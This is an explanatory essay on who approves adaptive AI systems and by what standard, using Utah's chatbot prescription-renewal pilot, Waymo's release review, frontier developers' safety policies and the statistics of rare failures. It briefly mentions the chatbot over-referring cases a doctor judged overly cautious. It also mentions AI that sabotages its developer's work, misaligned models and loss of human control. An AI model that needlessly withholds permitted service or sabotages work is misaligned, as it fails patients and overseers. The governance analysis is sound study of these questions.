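# Deployment approval and accountability for adaptive AI systems: who decides when a system is safe enough

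## What is approved, and why adaptive systems make approval harder

Deployment approval is the decision to use a particular version of a system in a particular setting, under any stated conditions. Hospitals, banks, carmakers, armed forces and AI companies make such decisions, and many of their procedures were developed for products that stay the same after release, which AI systems often don't. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour can change after approval, through retraining, learning in use, stored memory or replaced components. A locked system keeps the same model between approved releases. Whoever approves an adaptive system accepts some risk from a version that does not exist yet. This makes it harder to settle who may accept that risk, what evidence they need, and who is accountable for it afterwards.

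### A chatbot that renews prescriptions

In October 2025 three people signed a contract that allowed a chatbot to renew prescriptions in Utah. Matt Pavelle signed as chief executive of Doctronic, the company that built it. Zach Boyd signed for the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive rules for companies testing AI. Mark Steinagel signed for the Division of Professional Licensing, which would otherwise enforce the laws on who may prescribe. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), still headed "draft" despite the signatures, runs for 12 months and covers 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of about 190 listed drugs. The system may not start a treatment, change one, or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

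The permission widens in phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, doctors check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's engineers built the system, and the company did much of the testing. Its application relied on a study both founders co-wrote, which covered 500 urgent-care video and phone visits. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them. That is encouraging, but treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on an existing drug. In a larger company, the business owner (the manager who runs the service and wants its benefits) would take the case to an executive. At Doctronic, the two founders are co-chief executives and fill both roles, while patients are exposed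 to the risk.

Utah's medical licensing board had no part in the decision. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it learned of the system only once it was live, and asked the state to suspend it immediately. Steinagel and Boyd refused, answering in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, a doctor was still checking every renewal, and the board's role is advisory. Five AI specialists oversee the programme, and none is a doctor, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

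The signed agreement does not make clear who approved the system. One clause says the agreement is not "an endorsement or approval" by the state. On paper, Utah removed a legal obstacle and left Doctronic to judge whether the system was safe enough to run. But state officials also vetted the safety plan, can cancel the pilot at any time, and told the board it was "already operating safely at the standard of care." A patient could reasonably take this as approval.

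### Risk, and two questions for testers

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two definitions of risk from standards bodies. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes missed opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the safety definition for advanced AI. It is also the right one for Utah, because under the management definition Doctronic could count slow growth as a risk and weigh it against a patient's bad reaction.

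Residual risk is the probability and severity of harm that remain after safeguards are in place. Suppose a patient on a blood-pressure drug has started a second medicine that makes the first one dangerous. The chatbot asks about other medicines, checks for interactions, and passes complicated cases to a doctor. The residual risk is the chance that the dangerous combination gets past these safeguards, and the harm it would cause. This risk rises when phase one ends, even if the software doesn't change, because doctors then check prescriptions after they go to the pharmacy instead of before. Moving to the next phase therefore amounts to a new approval of the same program. Under the agreement, doctors review every phase-two decision, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample.

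Testers have two separate jobs. Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation is checking that such a system does what people need where they will use it. A tester can verify that the chatbot refuses drugs that aren't on the list by asking it for some. Validating it would mean finding out whether its patients stay as healthy as patients whose doctors handle renewals, which takes much longer. About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Most of the outcome measures come in later phases.

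### Who answers for a bad renewal

Take the blood-pressure patient again, and suppose the dangerous renewal goes through and the patient ends up in hospital.

Responsibility covers a task, while accountability covers the outcome, even when the work is delegated. An engineer maintains the interaction check, and in phase one a doctor reviews the result. Either may have done the job badly, or both may have done it properly and still missed the case. Somebody accountable must still explain why the service ran the way it did and what will change. The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Pavelle, who signed it, appears to be the accountable executive, the named senior person who must answer for the decision and its consequences, though no clause gives anyone that role.

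Courts decide who is legally liable for an injury and must pay. Ordinarily, the doctor who signed the prescription is liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether an AI company would carry the same liability, mostly because the question has not yet been brought to court. Under the agreement, an injured patient can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, although the company says it carries malpractice insurance for the AI. The state has promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. For the same injury, one person could be responsible, another accountable and a third liable, or nobody could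 be liable.

### Why one test cannot pass it

Some requirements suit a pass/fail test, such as the rule that the system must never renew a prescription for a controlled substance. A single such renewal is a defect, which the engineers fix before running the test again.

Deciding whether a renewal is sensible is different, because the system will get some cases wrong however long anyone works on it. In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9% the doctor wanted more information first, such as a lab result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

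That works out to six or seven requests in every hundred where the AI would have renewed and the first doctor would have waited, and about nine where it referred the request to a doctor unnecessarily. An unnecessary referral delays the patient, while an unwise renewal may do no harm or may lead to a hospital stay. The figures can't show whether the system passed unless someone has decided in advance how many of each error are tolerable. That decision turns a measurement into a go-live criterion, a condition a system must meet before people may use it. The agreement names the rates Doctronic must report, including how often it agrees with doctors, but doesn't give a number that would end a phase.

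Doctors disagree with each other, so the AI cannot be expected to match them perfectly. A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals and usually overruled the first, so at least one of the two agreed with the AI on 97% of its recommendations. The measured agreement rate can therefore vary by several percentage points depending on who reviews the cases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected in a joint letter that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the tool is safe for independent use across real patients. This seems right, especially since the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. Utah has since begun an independent review.

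Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that it knows how often the AI is too careful. Tuning would cut needless referrals, but it might well let through more renewals that a doctor would question. Whatever its effect, the 91% figure would apply only to the version before tuning.

### Five ways behaviour changes after approval

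The most familiar form of adaptation is periodic retraining, in which developers train the model on newer data and release the result. Doctronic promises this in its safety plan, with "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols." The agreement specifies the task, the drug list and the reviews, but it identifies the software only as the company's "artificial intelligence technology." Boyd's office must approve any amendment to the plan in writing, but it is unclear whether a retrained model counts as an amendment when the plan already provides for retraining. TechTarget reported Mello's warning about "scope creep," in which a vendor may significantly change a tool with far less scrutiny once customers have accepted it. Medical-device regulators have a procedure for approving planned changes in advance. *RADE* (2026), a paper on controlling deployed language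 models, lists the loss of earlier abilities among the known hazards of retraining.

Learning in use means that a system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, change in response to the people using it. The nearest commercial example may be Composer, a coding model. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a pipeline that turns users' reactions into training data and can produce a new version every five hours. This is very fast retraining rather than learning in use, since each version is a finished model that stays unchanged until the next one replaces it. It still makes approval much harder, because at full speed a week-long review would finish more than thirty versions behind.

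Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of such updating is "loss of certification", because test reports and outside sign-offs refer to one exact file, and any update to the weights produces a different one. Developers often round a model's weights to save space, and many slightly different values round to the same stored number. Liu and colleagues trained new facts into models while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to its stored number, so that rounding the updated weights reproduces the released file bit for bit. The models could recall 83 to 99% of the facts, but in one series of updates, learning the first batch alone lowered a model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, by 8.2 points. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the old validation still applies after an update. An approver who checked only the released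 file would find it unchanged, even though users were talking to a model that behaved differently.

A system's memory can change its behaviour even when its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), The Memory Company gave two frozen models a store of written rules drawn from feedback on earlier tasks. With the store empty, they did no better than the same models without one, but their success rates rose as it filled, while the comparison models' rates stayed flat. A test with an empty memory would have measured a weaker system than the one in use later. A system can also get worse by losing information. Coding assistants commonly summarise a long history to make room for more, and *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that three rounds of summarising preserved only 36.8% of what the assistant had known. If the lost information included an instruction never to delete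 customer records, the system would become less safe without anyone updating it.

A supplier may also change a component that the product depends on. Many products are built on another company's general-purpose model, and *RADE* notes that such a model's behaviour can drift between releases even as its overall capability improves. Products can depend on outside tools too. Doctronic's chatbot looks up each patient's latest prescription in an outside pharmacy database, and a fault there would change its decisions.

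Finally, conditions can change while the model stays the same. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict maintenance needs at the engineering company Bosch, using data on 25 product configurations over five years. A model trained on the early configurations had no data on the later ones. Methods that kept learning while retaining what they had learned from older products did more than 40% better on cost measures than the alternatives. This result casts doubt on freezing a model as the cautious option, because a locked system in a changing factory also gets worse, but less noticeably.

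Continuous learning in the weights is still the exception. *Memento-Skills* (2026) reports that developers deploy most language-model agents with frozen weights, and attributes this to cost and complexity. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* likewise finds that commercial assistants "overwhelmingly leave user weights frozen" and rely on memory of the conversation instead. Neither paper is a survey, and each makes a stronger case if freezing is common, since *Memento-Skills* adds an outside memory to compensate for frozen weights and *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* argues for updating them. But their findings agree, and Cursor's five-hour cycle is unusual. For most organisations, the changes to worry about are new releases, accumulating memory, suppliers' updates and a shifting environment.

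### The decision to release and the decision to use

Suppliers' updates matter so much because two parties often make separate approvals. A developer designs and trains a model and decides whether to release it. A deployer decides whether to use it for a particular purpose. According to *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, a deployer that trains the model further also becomes a developer. For example, Cursor's *Composer 2.5* explains that the company made its Composer product by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A bank that lets its programmers use Composer makes a third decision, about software that two other companies shaped.

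People disagree about whether developers or deployers should bear more responsibility. In its comments to NTIA, the Center for Data Innovation wanted regulators to focus on deployers, because they make the choices that matter most to the public. Other commenters pointed out that developers know things about a model that customers cannot find out, and that some dangers show up only when testers go beyond its intended use. NTIA concluded that both should be accountable, and that developers should tell deployers what a model is for while deployers report back what it actually does.

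Doctronic developed its renewal service and runs it, so for now one company makes both decisions. That may change as Utah's programme grows. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the programme now includes pilots by three more companies and that two health systems have signed on. A hospital that adopts such a tool can ask for the developer's test results, but they come from the developer's patients and the version the developer tested. The hospital still has to find out how well the tool works for its own patients and whether anyone will tell it when the model changes.

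## What "safe enough" can mean as a go-live criterion

Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets no pass mark for the chatbot. If the state wanted to add one, it could cap harmful renewals at a fixed number per 10,000, at the rate doctors make them, or at the lowest rate Doctronic can achieve at reasonable cost. It could also accept any rate that the benefits to patients outweigh, or require only that the service add little to the risk patients already run by taking medical questions to a general-purpose chatbot. The same system can pass one of these standards and fail another, so whoever picks the standard often makes much of the decision about whether to approve the system.

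### Five standards and their weak points

A fixed risk limit applies regardless of the benefits or what anyone else is doing, and a numerical limit is hard to argue away when a launch date is near. For example, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the highest risk an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public.

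With advanced AI, though, often nobody can tell whether a system has crossed a limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with preset capability limits for more than two years and found them far more ambiguous than it had expected, according to its announcement of the third version of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high, and longer laboratory trials take so much time that a stronger model is out before they finish. An approver can treat an unclear result as a fail, and Anthropic did add safeguards in such cases. This keeps the limit usable but makes it stricter in practice than its wording suggests.

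Comparing a system with the people who do the job now avoids having to invent a number for acceptable risk, and it starts from a risk that society already tolerates. But the result depends on which people are chosen. The average driver's record includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a driverless car could beat that average and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. One solution is to compare the system with a better driver. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its cars in one set of tests with a model driver who is "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Human benchmarks are less useful for jobs that no person has ever done, such as talking to millions of people at once.

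British safety law often requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The usual reading comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when an unsupported part of a mine roadway collapsed. Under this reading, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. For example, a taxi company should fit better brakes if they would cost $1 million and save a life, but it doesn't have to if they would cost $10 billion.

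On its own, ALARP is a test that a very dangerous machine could pass if nobody knew how to improve it. The Health and Safety Executive therefore combines ALARP with the risk ceiling. It rules out activities above the ceiling in all but exceptional cases, and it requires operators below the ceiling to keep reducing risk until further reductions cost too much. This suits adaptive systems rather well, because a safeguard that was too expensive at launch may be cheap a year later, and the operator then has to add it.

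Regulators approve cancer drugs that make patients very ill, because untreated cancer is worse. The general standard is that benefits must exceed risks. But a cancer patient bears the side effects and also gets the benefit, whereas a driverless taxi can benefit its passenger and injure someone else. Defenders of the standard can answer that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so nearly everyone gains over a lifetime. The strength of that answer depends on how the harm is distributed.

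Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a baseline of existing risk, which includes risk from competitors' systems. A chatbot that explains something found in standard chemistry textbooks adds almost none, so holding it back would do little to protect anyone. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so twenty successive models could together add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little.

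Developers can prevent a rival's careless release from making their next model look safer by comparing the model with a baseline fixed at a past date. One of the danger levels in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly compares a model's help with new kinds of weapon to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

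### Forty fewer deaths, ten more pedestrians

Suppose human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians. A company offers to replace all the drivers with driverless cars that would kill 60 people a year, 30 of them pedestrians.

The system easily meets an average-benefit criterion, because 40 fewer people die each year. But pedestrian deaths rise by half, from 20 to 30, while deaths among everyone else fall from 80 to 30, so five other people are saved for each additional pedestrian killed.

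The best argument for approval is that refusing it would also harm people. If nobody knew whether they would be walking or riding in a crash, everyone would choose the region with 60 deaths. Many people walk and ride about equally, and the cars are safer for them. But children, and adults who can't afford the taxis, mostly walk, and approval would increase their risk to reduce other people's. They never agreed to this, and the company earns its money from the passengers.

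The other standards handle the case differently. In a comparison with human drivers, the cars pass if all deaths are counted together and fail if pedestrian deaths are counted separately. The results are the same under marginal risk, because human drivers are what already exists. Under a fixed limit, the result depends on where the limit is set. The cars pass with a ceiling of 70 deaths but fail with a ceiling of 25 pedestrian deaths.

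ALARP is the most useful criterion here because it requires asking whether the company could reduce the 30 pedestrian deaths without giving up much, which the totals don't show. If driving more slowly near crossings would save 12 pedestrians a year and add two minutes to the average trip, the company should slow the cars down, and nobody needs to decide whether five lives are worth one. If no such fix exists, the region could still allow the cars on motorways, where almost nobody walks, and keep much of the benefit.

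A fall in total deaths seems necessary for approving a driverless car, but not sufficient. A company that only had to show this fall would have no reason to look for a slower speed.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo counts pedestrians separately as part of a long review. It runs this review before any major change, such as a safety-relevant software update, a new area or a new vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy*. It applies the standard of "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how the car industry's safety standards define safety. That phrase leaves "unreasonable" undefined, so Favarò and colleagues at Waymo set out to define it with twelve criteria.

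| Criterion | What Waymo looks at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the measurable tests for each written requirement, and how risky any failures are |
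| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car avoids crashes that other road users set in motion, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or slows down, including near fast roads |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
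| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | How the car copes with situations that could injure people badly, and how often testers discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every relevant bug, assuming the worst plausible outcome of each |
| Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed each risk that remains above "very low", and whether staff are resolving it on time |
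| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in the cars already on the road and act on them, if necessary by suspending the service |

The list combines several standards. The collision criteria rely on human benchmarks, while the "very low" threshold in risk management works more like a fixed limit. Waymo also looks for continuous improvement over earlier releases, which resembles ALARP. Some of the criteria, including system safety and risk management, partly check whether people did their work properly, because a team that skipped half its hazard analysis could easily produce a favorable crash forecast.

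Waymo bases its crash forecast on crashes and near misses from testing and past service, using simulation to estimate what would have happened if the near misses had gone differently. This gives it far more events than real crashes alone, but makes the forecast depend on the simulator's accuracy. How much such evidence can establish about very rare crashes is a separate problem.

Waymo sets or reconfirms a target for each criterion before the evaluation begins, so nobody can choose the target after seeing the results. The same people approve the targets and later the release, at three levels. Each method has an owner, a technical expert who proposes targets and writes a report on the new release's performance. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board makes the final decision and is accountable for the whole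 process.

The board decides whether and how the release will run. It can exclude conditions in which Waymo is less sure of the car, such as denser fog. It approves a staged rollout, in which the software reaches a growing share of the fleet while staff check that the cars behave as predicted. It also caps the fleet's mileage and divides the miles among cities. A fleet that seriously injures one person every 5 million miles will injure about two people in 10 million miles and twenty in 100 million, so the cap limits how many people are hurt even if the cars get no safer. Dividing the miles matters because approved "rain" can mean a drizzle in one city and a downpour in another.

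In effect, Waymo approves a version of the software for a certain number of miles in certain places. A Utah official could have written Doctronic's permission this way, with a cap on renewals and a separate allowance for each group of drugs.

The process is hard to judge from outside, partly because everyone involved works for Waymo, which wants to launch. The company still has a real form of independent challenge. A team separate from the owners of the methods writes the safety case (the documented argument that the process works), and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

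Favarò and colleagues also leave out the numerical targets, because they think industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks and can do so only after agreeing on what to measure. They point to other Waymo papers that explain how the company sets some of its targets. This is fair up to a point, but a reader of the twelve criteria can't tell whether a new release must be slightly safer than a human driver or ten times safer. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer and a co-author, hopes that publishing the process will help the public understand "what 'safe enough' truly looks like". The paper explains very well how Waymo reaches a decision, but it doesn't give readers enough information to check whether the decision was right.

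### Passing every test or weighing them together

According to the paper, a new Waymo release that meets eleven targets but misses the one for pedestrians could still launch. No criterion dominates the others, and missing a target does not automatically block a launch, although single events have blocked whole deployments in the past. The board weighs all the criteria together because Waymo doesn't think anyone can yet combine such different risks into one figure.

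Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes something much stricter. An authority would score each system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (whether it does what people intend), externality (effects on third parties), control (whether people can stop it) and auditability (whether its records are good enough to investigate). In high-risk uses, the system would need to reach the threshold on every one:

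approve only if R ≥ τ(R), A ≥ τ(A), E ≥ τ(E), C ≥ τ(C) and T ≥ τ(T)

Here T is auditability, and each τ is the threshold for that dimension, which depends on the country and the use. A hospital system that scored 95 on four dimensions and 60 on auditability would average 88, but the hospital couldn't use it if the auditability threshold were 70. Where lives are at stake, even the lower end of each score's margin of error would have to meet the threshold. Saparning allows low-risk office software to use a weighted average instead, and national-security systems to put control and auditability ahead of everything else.

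The formula needs some repair, because Saparning defines risk and externality as amounts of harm, yet the rule requires high scores on both. Presumably the scales are meant to run the other way. The idea is still clear, and its main attraction is that strengths elsewhere can't offset a weak point. If a board under pressure to launch is free to weigh all the results together, it will probably decide that the eleven good ones outweigh the weak one.

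Gates also have drawbacks. If each of twelve tests had an independent 5% chance of failing a safe release by chance, 46% of safe releases would fail at least one. The company would then be tempted to set the thresholds so low that nothing ever failed. Gates also allow a measure to block a release when it may not be reliable enough to do so. Waymo starts new criteria on an advisory basis and counts them formally only once it trusts them, which would be difficult if each had to be a gate from the start.

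Saparning's gates might not protect the pedestrians either. The risk score covers harm to everyone, so the cars that cut deaths from 100 to 60 could score well despite the ten extra pedestrian deaths. To protect pedestrians reliably, someone would have to set a separate gate for harm to them. Under Waymo's process, the board would at least see the pedestrian result, but it could decide to accept it.

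No record of results settles this, because Saparning's scheme is a proposal and Waymo doesn't publish how often its board has approved a release that missed a target. I expect a mixture to work best, with a few gates for harms that no benefit should excuse and that testers can measure well, and judgement for the rest. For driverless cars, "no worse for pedestrians than today" looks like a good candidate for a gate. For everything else, the board could publish which targets a release missed and why the board approved it anyway.

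### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they must show

Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose models, have no equivalent of crashes per million miles because the disasters that worry them most have never happened. OpenAI aims to manage risks of severe harm, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Its rule sounds like a fixed limit: OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless added safeguards bring the risk down far enough.

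To apply the rule, OpenAI first places a model in one of three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of human control. A model in the top cyber tier, for example, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. Staff then consider other evidence, such as human experts' attempts to misuse the model, and judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. If they approve the model, they record why the risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail.

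The tiers describe what a model can do rather than how much risk remains. A very capable model with strong safeguards could be safer than a weaker one that anybody can misuse. The framework sets no number for the acceptable level of risk, and it calls the decision about tiers a "holistic judgment". The tiers are presented as a fixed limit, but in practice the decision is closer to the one Waymo's board makes when it weighs its evidence, except that there are no crash statistics to consider.

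The rule can still slow a launch. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out, and in August 2026 it was delaying its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in 2023, set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, whatever other companies did.

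On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise. The new policy has one list of safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to following alone. Anthropic gave three reasons: the ambiguous thresholds, slow progress by governments, and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements without help. On the last point it cited the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

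Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which must estimate the residual risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The first report (February 2026) rated the risks as low and concluded, in two sentences with no figures, that the company's work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it listed included discounts for charities, tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks, published safety methods and advice to policymakers. Most of these benefits come from Anthropic's position as a leading company, so they are hard to weigh against the risk of a particular model.

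Published reasoning has an advantage over a private pass mark, because other people can challenge it. The August report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for some traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report therefore appeared while one of the safeguards it described had a large gap. This doesn't mean the risk was high, but the reliability of a cost-benefit test depends on how well the company knows its own safeguards.

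The August report concluded that Anthropic had again passed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company obviously can't be objective, though he praised it for disclosing so much. An outside check can help with this. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

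Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists it as current. None of the revisions restored the unilateral promise, although version 3.1 made clear that the company may pause even when no written commitment requires it.

### Whether competitors should change the standard

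In its policy, Anthropic argues that it should consider what its rivals do because the public faces the combined risk from every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. A strict standard that only one company follows could therefore leave everyone less safe.

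Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, adds that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise it, and earlier versions of the policy said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The correction is fair, but it also suggests that outsiders should put less weight on the policy's current promises.

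The main argument against judging a model by its marginal risk is that every company can reason this way at once. If ten developers each offer a model that could help a terrorist build the same weapon, the terrorist needs only one of them. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model's marginal risk is close to zero, because the other nine would still be available. All ten therefore stay on sale, even though withdrawing them all would remove the danger.

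The argument from competitors also fits some harms much better than others. It makes sense for misuse, because someone refused by one chatbot can go to another, but it makes little sense for accidents. If a Waymo car hits a cyclist, Waymo can't defend itself by saying that a rival's cars are worse, because the rival was not involved. The same goes for an AI system that sabotages work inside the company that built it. A developer that cites its competitors should at least have to say which kind of harm it means.

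Anthropic's policy includes some protection against abuse. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision, the company must publish a report comparing its safeguards with its rivals'. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors, must approve the report. The company also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. This seems to me the most valuable rule, because it lets competition affect the decision without making the danger look smaller.

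The policy also commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment covers what is probably the most important situation, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one is careless. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

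The commitments apply only to models deemed highly capable, which is a matter of judgement. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold.

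A rule that binds every developer would remove most of the problem, since no company would fall behind competitors by obeying it. Anthropic's policy makes the same point and recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and calls for laws that would require risk assessments and audits and limit how fast AI advances. He still rejects a halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first.

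Anthropic didn't wait for those laws. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, which shows that a company can slow down while its rivals keep going, but also means that Anthropic can reverse them.

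## What testing can show about rare failures

Suppose Utah did set a pass mark for Doctronic's chatbot of at most one harmful renewal in 10,000, and Doctronic ran 3,000 test cases and found no harmful renewals. That result would be weak evidence that the chatbot meets the standard. A chatbot with a rate of exactly one in 10,000 would produce no harmful renewals in 3,000 cases about 74% of the time, and one with five times that rate would still do so about 22% of the time.

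### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a system fails any one test. Its chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

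p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 1,000 failures. Doctronic would need 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the bound to Utah's hypothetical limit of one in 10,000.

The 0.1% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate could be zero. The tester knows only that a rate above 0.1% would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, so one bad renewal in 3,000 leaves a rate of 0.16% possible.

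The same arithmetic applies to the phases in Utah's agreement. If each of the first 250 patients has one renewal and the doctors who check them find none harmful, the bound is 1.2%. Another 1,000 renewals in the second phase, again with none found harmful, would lower it to 0.24%. After that, doctors check only a small sample. Doctronic could reach that point without a harmful renewal and still produce 240 in every 100,000.

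### Tests that fail together

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, and that they resemble real use. Both assumptions often fail.

Imagine that the 3,000 cases are really 30 patients, each described in 100 different ways, which is an easy mistake to make when a language model generates test cases by rewording a few examples. If the chatbot gets each patient right in every wording or wrong in every wording, Doctronic has really run 30 tests. The bound is about 10%, not 0.1%. Usually the truth is somewhere in between, and survey statisticians have a rough formula for the effective number of tests:

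n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and r is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If r is only 0.1, the 3,000 tests provide as much information as about 275 independent tests, and the bound rises to roughly 1.1%.

Failures can also share a cause once the system is in use. An average failure rate of 0.1% could come from one bad renewal in every thousand throughout the year, or from a single afternoon when the outside pharmacy database returns the wrong prescriptions and affects a thousand patients at once. A sample taken on ordinary days would miss the second problem.

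Safeguards can also fail together when their mistakes share a cause. Suppose a chatbot misses one dangerous drug combination in 100, and a second model that checks its work also misses one in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one miss in 10,000, but only if the models' mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same drug database and it lacks a dangerous combination, the second model won't catch the chatbot's mistake, and the real rate could be close to one in 100.

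Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), warned that test cases must be statistically representative of what the software will meet in operation. Good testers prefer the hardest cases, because that's where the faults are, but a suite of hard cases can make a system look much worse than it is. To turn the results into a failure rate, somebody has to know how common each kind of case is, and the rate will leave out any case that no tester thought of. If a chatbot fails 2% of cases that involve kidney disease and no others, and 15% of its real patients have kidney disease, its overall failure rate is about 0.3%.

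### How far a car would have to drive

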